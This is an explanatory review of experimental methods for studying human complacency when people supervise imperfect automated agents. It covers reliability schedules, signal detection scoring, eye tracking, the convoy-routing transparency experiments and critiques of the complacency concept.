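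Knowing that an agent is right 90 percent of the time is little help in judging whether it is worth having. In *Predicting the Effects of Automation Reliability Rates on Human-Automation Team Performance*, Hillesheim and Rusnock (2016) measured reliability as the share of routes that an automated teammate drew correctly in a tablet game. A new spaceship appears every two seconds, and the player draws a line to guide it to the planet of the same colour. If a ship has had no route for two seconds, the teammate draws a straight one. Hillesheim and Rusnock built a computer model of the game from the records of 36 people whose teammate always chose the correct planet, then made the simulated teammate send some ships to the wrong one. When one in ten of its routes was wrong, the team's average score fell from about 7,100 to 4,100, which was worse than a person playing alone. In earlier research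 that they summarise, however, aids that diagnose faults improved performance whenever their reliability was above 80 percent.

The low scores in the spaceship game are predictions, since nobody played with the faulty teammate. The model also assumed that people would redraw wrong routes the same way they redrew correct ones. Real players might watch more closely after a few ships had gone off course.

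The type of error matters as much as the number. Suppose an alarm monitors a machine for 100 minutes, and the machine has a fault in 20 of them. An alarm that never sounds is right in the other 80 minutes, so it is 80 percent reliable even though it detects no faults. An alarm that sounds in all 20 faulty minutes and in 20 others is also 80 percent reliable. A person using the silent alarm has to look for faults all the time, while someone using the second can ignore the machine until the alarm sounds, but then has to check whether there is a fault, because half of the alarms are false.

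Hillesheim and Rusnock describe an experiment by Dixon and Wickens with unmanned aircraft in which false alarms made people detect system failures more slowly and less often than people with no automation did. Misses made people trust and rely on the automation less. Someone who responds late after many false alarms may look complacent when they have actually stopped believing the alarm. An experimenter who reports only overall reliability can't distinguish complacency from this loss of trust.

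How much participants should check also depends on what they know about the failures. Those told beforehand that an agent fails on one event in five have a reason to check from the start, while those told nothing have to work out the failure rate and may check too little at first only because they haven't seen enough of the agent. *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Fan in which people who knew about an agent's errors adjusted their trust better and performed better, although too much detail overloaded them.

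### An agent that switches between two states

Rodriguez (2023), in *“Good Enough” Agents*, describes a game in which a person and two software agents chase a target around a square arena two units wide. Each agent works out where to go four times a second. In its normal state, it heads straight there. In its disturbed state, the software shifts the destination by 0.8 units in a random direction, which changes at every step, so the agent moves erratically but still roughly follows its course. Earlier studies had already covered plainly broken systems, so Rodriguez did not make the agent stop altogether.

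Two probabilities control the switching. At each step, a normal agent becomes disturbed with probability *a*, and a disturbed agent returns to normal with probability *b*. Let *d* be the share of steps that the agent spends disturbed in the long run. The agent must enter the disturbed state as often as it leaves it, so

(1 − *d*) × *a* = *d* × *b*, which gives *d* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

A disturbed spell lasts exactly *k* steps if the agent stays disturbed *k* − 1 times and then recovers, which has probability (1 − *b*)^(*k*−1) × *b*. The average spell lasts 1/*b* steps.

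In the high-reliability condition, *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.20, so the agent is disturbed about 9 percent of the time (0.02/0.22), in spells that average 5 steps (1.25 seconds). In the low-reliability condition, *a* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.10, so the agent is disturbed 75 percent of the time, in spells that average 10 steps (2.5 seconds). Measured as the share of time the agent is undisturbed, reliability is about 91 percent in the high condition and 25 percent in the low one.

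Rodriguez reports a share of 10 percent and an average spell of 4 steps for the high-reliability condition, and 75 percent and 8 steps for the low-reliability condition. The shares match the formula, apart from rounding, but the spells are shorter than it predicts. One reason is that each round ends after 30 seconds, or 120 steps, which cuts off any spell still under way. If every round starts in the normal state, this lowers the expected averages to about 4.8 and 9.3 steps. Rodriguez may also have left out the step on which each spell begins, which would lower the averages to 3.8 and 8.3, close to the reported figures, but this is a guess.

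The formula also shows how much the percentage conceals. Three agents could each be disturbed for 9 percent of a long session:

| *a* | *b* | Average normal spell | Average disturbed spell | Disturbances caught by a glance every 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.5 seconds | 0.25 seconds | 1% |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 12.5 seconds | 1.25 seconds | 6% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 250 seconds | 25 seconds | 69% |

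The last column assumes that a person recognises a disturbance whenever a glance falls within it. With the same checking habit, a person would catch almost none of one agent's failures and over two-thirds of another's, although both agents are equally reliable. Even a person who never looked away would probably miss the shortest disturbances. Rodriguez similarly points out that an agent that alternates between the two states at every step would correct each error before anyone could see it.

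### Schedules of failure

The failure rate can stay constant during a session or alternate between levels. Participants have a fair chance of learning a constant rate. In the 1993 experiment, alternating the rate led people to catch far more failures. An experimenter who alternates the rate has to report how long each period lasts, because people have much more time to form an opinion of the agent when the rate switches every ten minutes than when it switches every minute.

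A declining schedule tests whether people notice that an agent is getting worse. Suppose an agent's reliability falls from 95 to 65 percent over six blocks. A person who keeps up with the change should check it more in each block, but people also get tired and gain practice during a session. A second group could have the same blocks in reverse order, so that both groups work with a 65 percent reliable agent, one in the first block and the other in the last. Tiredness could still affect that comparison, so a third group would need an agent with a constant reliability of 65 percent. If people with the declining agent catch fewer failures in the last block than people in the third group, their earlier experience with a more reliable agent is a likely reason.

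On a single-failure schedule, the agent works perfectly until it fails once, usually late in the session. Most people who use dependable equipment experience its failures in roughly this way. The drawback is that the experimenter can test each participant's response to a first failure only once. Anyone who notices the failure will expect another and will probably check more from then on.

For that reason, many experimenters prefer to give each participant one level of reliability. Rodriguez assigned 52 people to the high-reliability agents and 52 to the low-reliability ones, so no one's experience with one kind of agent could affect how they treated the other. But this design needs enough participants to average out differences in skill and in how often people naturally check.

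In a within-participant design, everyone works at every reliability level, so the experimenter can compare each person with themselves. Daronnat and colleagues needed only 30 participants for five agents and a condition with no agent. They varied the order of the agents to spread any practice effects evenly. A bad agent can still make people more suspicious of the next one, but varying the order means that the next one isn't always the same agent.

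### Close to perfect reliability

Software in real operations usually fails much less often than the agents in these experiments, and near-perfect reliability is hard to study because failures are so rare. The gauge task has 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, or 192 in a two-hour session. Automation that caught 99 percent of them would miss about two. If it caught 99.9 percent, a participant would wait more than ten hours, on average, for a single miss.

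Experimenters tend to schedule one failure and record whether each person detects it. If 8 of 20 people do, the detection rate is 40 percent, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. Experimenters also learn little about any individual from one failure, because a person who missed it may just have been unlucky.

In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. They also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, people trusted the automation more and monitored it less well, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system and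 when the displays were more demanding to check.

This result extends the concern that Parasuraman and colleagues raised in 1992 about systems that are more than 99 percent reliable. It doesn't show that trust caused the poor monitoring, because higher reliability could have separately raised trust and made failures harder to detect. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) reports that operators who expressed more trust and confidence in automation and said they used it more often were worse monitors overall. This is better evidence that trust plays a role, but it is still a correlation.

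If monitoring gets worse as reliability rises, some of the decline may occur because rare faults are harder to spot, even if people's attitude to the software has not changed. A control group could look for equally rare faults on displays with no automation. Only a decline beyond that group's would be due to the automation.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people who were not pilots on a flight simulation whose automation had low, moderate or high reliability. After ten minutes of manual practice, half the groups trained with the automation for 30 minutes and half for 60. High constant reliability increased complacency, whereas in the 1993 experiment the level of constant reliability seemed to make no difference. The later result deserves some weight because its six groups would have had 20 people each if split evenly, far more than the subgroups of the 1992 study.

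However, Singh and colleagues defined complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. This definition leaves out how much checking the task required, so their result shows that people caught fewer failures when reliability was high, but not that they checked too little. They did record false alarms, which is useful because a person who presses the key at the slightest doubt will catch more failures without watching more carefully. Participants with high constant reliability also rated their mental workload lower after the sessions than before, perhaps because they were monitoring less or had just become used to the tasks.

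In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) examined performance, trust and where people look when they monitor a system that almost never fails. In the summary accompanying their data, they recommend designing for the individual operator and taking several measures in real time. An eye tracker would help when there is only a single failure to analyze, because it records thousands of glances per person. The experimenter can then tell whether someone had stopped looking long before the failure or just happened to be looking elsewhere when it occurred.

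### Capability, strategy and predictability

An agent can fail to find something because it looked in the wrong place or because it didn't recognise the thing when it saw it. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, varied these two causes separately. Eighty people played an online game in which they had 20 seconds to search a hidden grid of 49 circles for the 5 to 15 that had orange centres. A person couldn't cover the whole grid alone in that time. Each participant moved a spotlight over the grid while an agent searched the same area and left a visible trail.

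The agent's strategy was to sweep the grid row by row, wander at random, or go straight to each orange centre. It reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of the centres it passed over, and this percentage was its capability. After each search, participants entered their own count, saw the agent's report and estimated the total. They knew that agents could differ in ability, but not by how much. The agent's colour indicated its capability, so participants could learn which colour went with which capability.

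Calling the least capable agent "20 percent reliable" would be misleading. Suppose there are ten orange centres. An agent that goes straight to all ten but reports only 20 percent of them will report two, while an agent that wanders over three and reports all of them will report three. The second agent is nominally more reliable but seems only slightly more helpful. A participant who knew the first agent's strategy and capability could also multiply its report by five to get the exact total, but could not work out the total from the wandering agent's report.

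The participant's best response also depends on both. Searching the agent's trail again makes sense if the agent overlooks most of what it passes, but wastes time if the agent reports everything and only wanders. Dekarske and colleagues expected that people might search the same places as the agent until they had worked out how well it performed. An experimenter could measure checking by this overlap, and a drop in overlap with a 20 percent agent would be a much better sign of complacency than the same drop with a 100 percent agent.

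Dekarske and colleagues measured trust, not complacency. An earlier analysis of the game found that people gave higher trust ratings to more capable agents and to agents whose strategy was easier to follow. The new analysis compared a group whose agents changed capability from trial to trial with a group whose agents kept the same capability for 21 trials at a time. A model that accounted for trial order worked better for the group with frequent changes. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that people may give extra weight to recent experience. If so, an agent with 50 percent capability will seem worse after one with 100 percent than after one with 20 percent, and a within-participant experiment that ignores trial order will not detect this effect.

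Daronnat and colleagues asked whether an agent's errors matter less when people can predict them. In their game, missiles fall on a row of cities, and an agent aims a gun at the missiles. The participant can take over the aiming at any time, and only the participant can fire. Two of the agents hit about 70 percent of their targets when tested without a person, and two hit about 30 percent. In each pair, one agent always erred in the same direction, such as above and to the right of the missile, while the other's errors had no consistent direction.

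| Agent | Time the person controlled the aim, per 90-second round | Missiles destroyed | Trust, from 1 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 25 seconds | 64% | – |
| Accurate, predictable | 5 seconds | 82% | 7.8 |
| Accurate, unpredictable | 11 seconds | 72% | 6.3 |
| Inaccurate, predictable | 24 seconds | 60% | 2.2 |
| Inaccurate, unpredictable | 28 seconds | 58% | 2.2 |
| Perfect | 1 second | 98% | 10.6 |

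(The method section of the paper swaps the labels of the accurate and inaccurate agents. The results, and Daronnat (2021), in *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, agree on the version given here.)

People took control from the accurate agent for about half as long when its error was predictable as when it was unpredictable. Those with the predictable agent also destroyed more missiles, so an experimenter who looked only at control times might mistake their behavior for complacency. They had probably learned to allow for an error that was always the same. With the inaccurate agents, predictability made little difference to trust, and people spent about as long aiming as they did with no agent.

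Time in control is also an incomplete measure of checking, and Daronnat and colleagues suggest recording how long people monitor the agent without correcting it. The participant has to fire every shot, so nobody can leave the whole job to the agent. They designed the game that way to make complacency less likely, so it would be poorly suited to studying complacency.

For a later experiment in the thesis, Daronnat built separate agents that made different kinds of error. One made lapses, which are errors of omission, and the others made slips or mistakes, which involve doing the wrong thing. Separating these errors helps in studying complacency, because an omission leaves nothing on the screen to attract a person's attention.

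### When one agent is worse than another

When a team includes several agents of different quality, people don't always judge each one separately. In *Moderators of Trust and Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) used a simulated search of an office building. Participants had advice from two teammates as they judged video clips that might show a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. They adjusted their trust and reliance to each teammate's actual reliability, but when the two differed in reliability, each one's reliability also affected how participants saw and used the other.

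The size and direction of this effect depended on whether participants thought they were working with two people, two similar robots or two different robots. This may be because more than one process is involved. When two robots look alike, people may assume that they share the same faults, so an error by one lowers confidence in both. When they look different, the worse robot may make the better one seem more dependable than it is, so people could become complacent about the better robot even if its performance has not changed.

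Another, simpler explanation for some spill-over is that correcting a bad agent leaves less time for checking a good one. If people treat several agents as one system, as participants seem to have treated the three displays in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, they will also check the best agent more than it needs and the worst too little.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep one agent 95 percent reliable for all participants and pair it with a second agent that is 95 percent reliable for some and 60 percent reliable for others. Any difference in how participants treat the first agent must then come from the second agent. If the software also corrected the second agent's errors automatically after showing them, those errors would take less of participants' time, and any remaining difference would more likely reflect what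 participants had come to believe.

Ross also found that after a teammate made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with its next recommendation if the teammate was a human than if it was a robot that had made the same error. Experimenters who compare human and AI partners should therefore examine the recommendations right after a failure separately from the rest.

### Checking that the manipulation worked

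Before interpreting what participants did, the experimenter should confirm that the agent failed as planned. A scripted schedule makes this easy, but a random one can produce very different sessions, with some participants seeing more failures than others by chance. With the high-reliability settings in the pursuit game, an agent that starts a round in the normal state has about a 9 percent chance of staying in that state for the whole round. Dekarske and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same random sequence for everyone in a group, so all of them saw the agents make identical movements. If the sequences differ between participants, the analysis should use the failures each person saw.

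The experimenter also has to check whether the change made the agent less useful. Daronnat and colleagues first ran their agents through the task without people to match their accuracy. But an agent can behave differently once it has teammates. In the pursuit game, teams captured the target more often when their agents were disturbed. Because the disturbed agents were more useful, a participant who relied on them just as much was hardly complacent.

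Finally, researchers can check whether people noticed the difference in reliability. Trust ratings in the pursuit game did not differ between the two conditions, and Rodriguez suggests that people may not have been able to perceive the difference in how long the disturbances lasted. Trust ratings are an indirect test, because someone can notice an error and still trust the agent. Asking people how often the agent failed is more direct, though their estimates may be poor for very good agents. Daronnat and colleagues cite luggage-screening research by Chavaillaz in which people judged the reliability of low-performing agents more accurately than that of high-performing ones.

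In a study of complacency, this last check can be hard to interpret. If participants report no failures, the errors may have been too subtle to see, or the participants may have stopped looking, which is what the experiment is trying to measure. To tell which, the experimenter can have a separate group watch the same agent with no other task and mark every error they see. If this group catches nearly all of the errors and the busy participants catch few, the errors were visible. If this group misses them too, the experimenter needs to make the failures easier to see before testing anyone for complacency.

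## Measuring complacency from behaviour

After confirming that the agent failed as planned and that participants could see the failures, an experimenter can look for complacency in what the participants did. The main measures are missed failures, response times, incorrect acceptances, overrides, the information participants open before deciding, and gaze. Each can change for reasons unrelated to complacency, but those reasons differ between measures, so combining two or three is much more informative than using one alone.

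### Missed failures and response times

The software records when each failure starts and ends and when the participant presses a key. A press during a failure counts as a detection, and the score is the share of failures the participant missed. The experimenter also has to count false alarms, which are presses when nothing was wrong, because a person who presses readily will miss fewer failures without watching more closely.

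A continuous task has no set number of occasions on which a person could raise a false alarm, so the experimenter can divide the session into windows and count those without a failure. For example, a ten-minute block has 60 ten-second windows. If the automation misses two malfunctions, about 58 windows contain no failure, and the false alarm rate is the share of those windows in which the person pressed a key.

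A participant may also see the failure but decide to finish correcting the aircraft's course first. If the gauge resets itself before they finish, the failure is recorded as a miss.

Response time can distinguish between people with the same detection rate. Someone who glances at a gauge every three seconds sees a failure 1.5 seconds after it happens, on average, and someone who glances every nine seconds sees it after 4.5. The recorded time also includes recognising the problem and deciding what to do, so a careful person who confirms the fault before responding can take as long as an inattentive one.

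A missed failure has no response time, which can make inattentive people look fast. Suppose a person would have responded to five failures after 4, 6, 8, 12 and 14 seconds, but the software resets the gauge after ten. The average of the three recorded times is 6 seconds, while the average of all five would have been 8.8. The experimenter can avoid this bias by recording each miss as "more than ten seconds" and using survival analysis, which is designed for such data.

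### Acceptances and overrides

When an agent makes recommendations, experimenters usually measure complacency as the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts. When the agent acts without asking, they can count overrides, the times when the person cancels its action or takes control. A low number of overrides may mean that people have stopped supervising the agent. It may also mean that the agent has improved, that its errors are too small to be worth correcting, that the controls are awkward, or that people examined the agent's plans carefully and agreed with them.

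The experimenter should therefore score rejections separately for the occasions when the agent was right and when it was wrong. Signal detection theory, a method that grew out of radar research in the 1950s, combines the two rates. Suppose Anna and Ben each receive 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
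| Right recommendations rejected | 9 of 180 (5%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.90 | 0.51 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.70 | 0 |

They each accepted eight wrong recommendations, so they have the same count of incorrect acceptances. Signal detection theory assumes that every recommendation gives a person some impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions vary, but wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average. The person rejects a recommendation when the impression passes a cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong recommendations, in standard deviations. The criterion is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between those averages, so a positive value means that the person is reluctant to reject.

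If *H* is the share of wrong recommendations rejected and *F* is the share of right ones rejected, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For Anna, *z*(0.60) is 0.253 and *z*(0.05) is −1.645, so *d′* is 1.90 and *c* is 0.70. For Ben, *z*(0.40) is −0.253, so *d′* is 0.51 and *c* is 0.

Anna can tell right recommendations from wrong ones fairly well but rejects only those that look very suspicious. If she moved her cut-off to the midpoint, she would reject about 83 percent of the wrong recommendations and 17 percent of the right ones. Ben's cut-off is already at the midpoint, and he misses wrong recommendations because he can hardly tell them from right ones. Telling him to be more suspicious would only make him reject more recommendations of both kinds.

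Anna's reluctance looks more like complacency, but it may be justified because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, her best cut-off is the one that gives the fewest mistakes, which is ln(9)/*d′*, or about 1.16. She would then reject only 42 percent of the wrong recommendations and make about 15 mistakes instead of 17. By that standard she is slightly too suspicious. If accepting a wrong recommendation is nine times as serious as rejecting a right one, the best cut-off is zero and she is much too accepting. The experimenter has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is before calling her acceptances complacent.

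The experimenter also can't tell from these scores whether Anna looked at the evidence. She may have examined all 200 recommendations with moderate care, or examined 63 percent of them and accepted the others unread. Her totals would be the same in the second case if she rejected 95 percent of the wrong recommendations she examined and 8 percent of the right ones. Ben's low sensitivity could mean that he studied the evidence and misunderstood it, or that he ignored it and guessed. To find out, the experimenter needs a record of what each of them checked.

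### Recording what people check

One way to record what people check is to hide each reading behind a button. The software logs which readings a person opens and whether they open them before accepting the agent's output. Opening a reading doesn't prove that the person understood it, and someone who remembers a recent value has a good reason not to open it again. The buttons also make checking more work than it would be on an ordinary display, which may discourage people from checking.

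In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They measured complacency by comparing the information a participant checked for each diagnosis with the information needed to verify it. If a diagnosis required four readings, for example, a person who opened three would have made 75 percent of the necessary checks. Participants generally checked too little by this standard, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked especially poorly. Participants who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked more.

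This measure comes close to the definition of complacency because it compares actual checking with a stated requirement. But the requirement is to verify every diagnosis fully, however rarely the aid is wrong and whatever else the person has to do. Someone who makes 75 percent of the checks may be saving time sensibly.

An eye tracker records gaze without requiring the person to press buttons. It estimates where the person is looking many times a second, and software groups these samples into fixations, the pauses during which the eye stays on one spot. The experimenter divides the screen into areas of interest, such as the gauges and the tracking window, and counts the fixations in each. The intervals between looks at an area are usually a better measure than the total time spent looking at it. A person who looks at the gauges for 60 seconds of a ten-minute block may have glanced at them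 for one second in every ten, or stared at them for one minute and ignored them for the other nine. Only a person who glanced regularly would catch most failures that last ten seconds.

Gaze measures can also miss checks, because people notice some changes from the corner of the eye. They can also count looks in which the person took nothing in. Eye trackers lose data too. In one of the convoy experiments described below, only 36 of 60 participants had complete eye recordings.

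### How much checking is enough

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even a person who monitors as well as possible will miss some. Suppose that a person's other tasks are demanding enough that looking once every 20 seconds is the best compromise. Someone who does this will still miss half of all ten-second failures, so an experimenter who counts misses would call them complacent. Counting misses can also overlook complacency, because someone who looks only once a minute still has about a 3 percent chance of catching both failures in a block that contains two.

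Moray and Inagaki therefore wanted experimenters to compare how often a person checks with a monitoring benchmark, which is the best rate of checking given the failure rate, the consequences of checking or not checking, and the person's other duties.

In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the gauge experiment with an eye tracker. People using automation with constant, high reliability detected fewer of its failures and looked at the gauges less, so their missed failures were unlikely to be just bad luck. But showing that they looked too little would also require a benchmark for how often they should have looked.

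A simple calculation shows how an experimenter could derive one. Suppose failures occur at random, λ times per second on average, and each stays visible for *W* seconds. A glance costs *g*, in lost performance on the other tasks, and a missed failure costs *L*. A person who glances every *T* seconds, where *T* is at least *W*, catches a share *W*/*T* of the failures. The average cost per second is

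*g*/*T* + λ*L*(1 − *W*/*T*) = λ*L* + (*g* − λ*LW*)/*T*.

If *g* is less than λ*LW*, glancing more often helps until *T* equals *W*, after which extra glances catch nothing new. If *g* is greater than λ*LW*, the best policy is never to look. In the gauge task, *W* is ten seconds. The better automation leaves two failures per 600 seconds, so glancing every ten seconds is worthwhile if missing a failure is more than 30 times as bad as making a glance. The worse automation leaves seven, so the threshold is about 9 times. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a glance, the best interval is ten seconds for both. If it is 20 times as bad, the best policy is to glance every ten seconds at the worse automation and ignore the better one.

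*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a fuller model of this kind for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model's best strategy for sampling the displays was the same whatever the automation's reliability. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention in a way that incurred higher costs. This is better evidence of complacency than any count of misses because, if the model's costs are realistic, the automation's high reliability did not justify neglecting it.

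However, the conclusion depends on how disruptive each glance is assumed to be. In the simple calculation, 20 seconds is never the best interval, because every glance is equally disruptive. If frequent glances are increasingly disruptive, for instance because the aircraft drifts further with each interruption, an interval in between can be best, and the best interval then depends on the failure rate. An experimenter could remove much of this uncertainty by paying participants at announced rates for each task and using the same rates in the model.

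### The dispute about circular reasoning

Dekker and Hollnagel criticised the concept more broadly in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They argued that complacency, like several other popular terms in the field, renames a problem without explaining it, and that using it to explain a missed failure is circular when that failure is the only evidence of complacency. Defining complacency as overconfidence or a lack of suspicion doesn't help, because those terms are just as vague. They also objected that claims about complacency are nearly impossible to disprove, since any oversight can be made to fit them afterwards.

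Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, mainly defending three related concepts: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from the person's performance. The same defence works for complacency if the experimenter measures checking separately from failures. The claim that poor checking causes missed errors could then be disproved, because people who check less than the benchmark might detect as many errors as everyone else. Bahner and colleagues' experiment tested the claim in this way and supported it.

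The reply does not justify experiments that measure only misses. Dekker and Hollnagel seem right about those, and about accident reports that infer a crew's state of mind from the crash. The standard definition of complacency causes another problem, because it requires poor checking to have harmed performance. If an experimenter selects people who both checked too little and missed failures, then reports that complacent people miss failures, the result is true by definition. To test whether poor checking is connected to misses, the experimenter should classify people by their checking alone and look at their misses afterwards.

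### The convoy-routing experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory that combined several of these measures. Each participant supervised a convoy of one crewed vehicle, one ground robot and one drone as it moved through a simulated town. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. The participant also watched the camera feeds for armed people, read messages from a commander and answered questions about the situation.

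The three missions lasted about 30 minutes each. In each mission, RoboLeader made six recommendations, four of which were correct, so it was 67 percent reliable. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, and the commander's messages sometimes reported that a hazard had cleared. Participants therefore had enough information to choose the right route without the agent. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, after which the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it.

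In each experiment, Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, which saw different amounts of the agent's reasoning. The first group saw only that the agent recommended a change of route. The second also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw all of this and how many hours earlier the agent had received the information. In Experiment 1, the map showed hazards on the current route only. In Experiment 2, it also showed hazards on the proposed route, and the agent's explanations covered every hazard and how much weight the agent gave it.

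Over three missions, each person faced 6 wrong recommendations and 12 right ones. The table gives the average for each group.

| Experiment and reasoning shown | Wrong ones accepted, of 6 | Right ones rejected, of 12 | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 1: reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 1: reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
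| 2: none | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| 2: reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 2: reason and age of report | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The values in the last two columns are rough. They come from applying the signal-detection formulas to the group averages, because Wright and colleagues used signal detection only for the search for armed people. A later comparison in the same publication gives somewhat different averages for Experiment 1. For the group that saw the age of the report, it lists an average of 0.34 wrongly rejected recommendations instead of 0.75.

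In Experiment 1, people who saw the agent's reason accepted about a third as many wrong recommendations as people who did not see it. Also showing the age of the report removed most of this benefit. Both differences were statistically significant. Six of the eight participants who accepted all six wrong recommendations were in the group that saw no reason. In Experiment 2, the three groups did not differ significantly.

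Participants in Experiment 1 had some reason to accept recommendations. They had no information about the proposed route, but the experimenters had told them it was at least as safe as the original. If so, accepting a wrong recommendation would at worst mean an unnecessary detour, while rejecting a right one could send the convoy towards a bomb. A person who accepted whenever in doubt may have been weighing those risks sensibly. This could explain why people accepted so many wrong recommendations overall, but not why the groups differed, since they all received the same assurance.

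Without any reasoning from the agent, people accepted 3.25 wrong recommendations in Experiment 1 and only 1.00 in Experiment 2. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacent behaviour. But rejections of right recommendations also rose, from 0.85 to 3.75, which suggests a different interpretation. Sensitivity hardly changed, while the criterion fell from about 0.8 to −0.2. People were much readier to reject the agent's advice in Experiment 2, but little better at telling when it was wrong. They probably had more reason to reject it once the map showed hazards on the proposed route. They made 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, when accepting every recommendation would have scored 12. This was slightly lower than the 14.1 in Experiment 1, but the difference was not significant.

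Wright and colleagues also used decision time to separate complacency from honest mistakes. They reasoned that someone who accepts a wrong recommendation quickly has probably given it little thought, while someone who accepts it slowly has probably considered it and made a mistake. In Experiment 2, people who saw the agent's reason took 14.4 seconds on average to accept a wrong recommendation and 11.3 seconds to reject one. Wright and colleagues interpret the longer time as a sign of errors in judgement. However, only 12 people in that group had accepted any wrong recommendations, and the difference was not significant.

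Experiment 1 doesn't fit this interpretation well. The group that made the fewest incorrect acceptances also made them fastest, in 6.1 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds in the other two groups. If speed indicated complacency, that group's mistakes would be the most complacent. The explanations may simply have made decisions easier, including the wrong ones. Decision time includes reading, thinking and hesitation, and the total doesn't show how long each took.

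### Using eye movements to explain the errors

In Experiment 1, the group shown no reasoning and the group shown the most reasoning both accepted many wrong recommendations, but the causes may have differed. People who saw no explanation might have accepted the advice without consulting the map or the messages, which would be complacency. People who saw the reason and the age of the report might have consulted everything but been unable to combine it, because they misunderstood the information or had too much of it.

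These explanations predict different eye movements. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared how participants looked at different areas of the screen and considered this alongside their decisions. They concluded that participants who saw none of the agent's reasoning were probably complacent, while those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information.

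The instructions make the second conclusion plausible. The experimenters told participants what the age of a report meant but not how to use it. A bomb warning from six hours ago could be out of date, or it could mean that nobody had cleared the bomb in six hours. Someone who couldn't decide between these two readings might well have followed the agent.

The group that saw the age of the report also answered questions about its surroundings better than the group that saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues suggest that members of the first group neglected the route decisions to watch the area around the convoy. That would count as complacency only if they should have given the route more attention, and neither experiment set a benchmark for how much attention it needed.

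Three other eye measures (pupil size, number of fixations and average fixation length) did not differ significantly between the groups in Experiment 1. Researchers use them to estimate mental effort, and they do not show whether a person looked at the relevant evidence.

A future version of the experiment could use Bahner and colleagues' method. For each of the 18 decisions, the experimenter would list the evidence that settles it, perhaps one map icon and one message from the commander. The eye tracker would show whether the person had looked at both before deciding, counting a message read when it arrived. An incorrect acceptance would suggest complacency if the person had not looked at both, and would more likely be a misunderstanding if they had. Being too busy would be an unlikely reason for not looking, because the simulation paused for each decision.

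### Can a questionnaire identify complacent people?

Behavioural measures are laborious and describe how a person acted in one task. Many researchers have therefore also used the Complacency Potential Rating Scale (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993), a questionnaire meant to measure a person's general tendency towards complacency. Respondents rate their agreement with 16 scored statements, most of them about trust in automated devices.

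If the scale works, people with high scores should check an agent's recommendations less and accept more of them, right or wrong. Wright and colleagues gave the scale to everyone in the convoy experiments. In Experiment 1, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in how many wrong recommendations they rejected, how much they trusted the agent or how well they knew the situation.

In Experiment 2, high scorers rejected fewer wrong recommendations, as expected. But they also rejected more right ones, and rated the agent as less trustworthy and less usable. A person inclined to accept whatever the agent proposes should reject fewer of both kinds. In signal-detection terms, the high scorers had lower sensitivity, like Ben, with no clear tendency to accept. They may have found the task harder, or used the evidence less well.

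The labels "high" and "low" complacency potential may also be the wrong way round. Wright and colleagues describe the answers as running from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree", so people who trust machines would have received low totals unless the researchers reversed most of these numbers before adding them up. This is only a guess. It would explain why the supposedly complacent participants trusted the agent less, but not why they accepted more wrong recommendations.

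Wright and colleagues also divided people at the middle score of each experiment, which was 39.5 in the first and 37 in the second. Someone who scored 38 would have been classed as having low complacency potential in the first experiment and high potential in the second. Dividing people this way loses information, because it treats a score just above the middle the same as the highest score.

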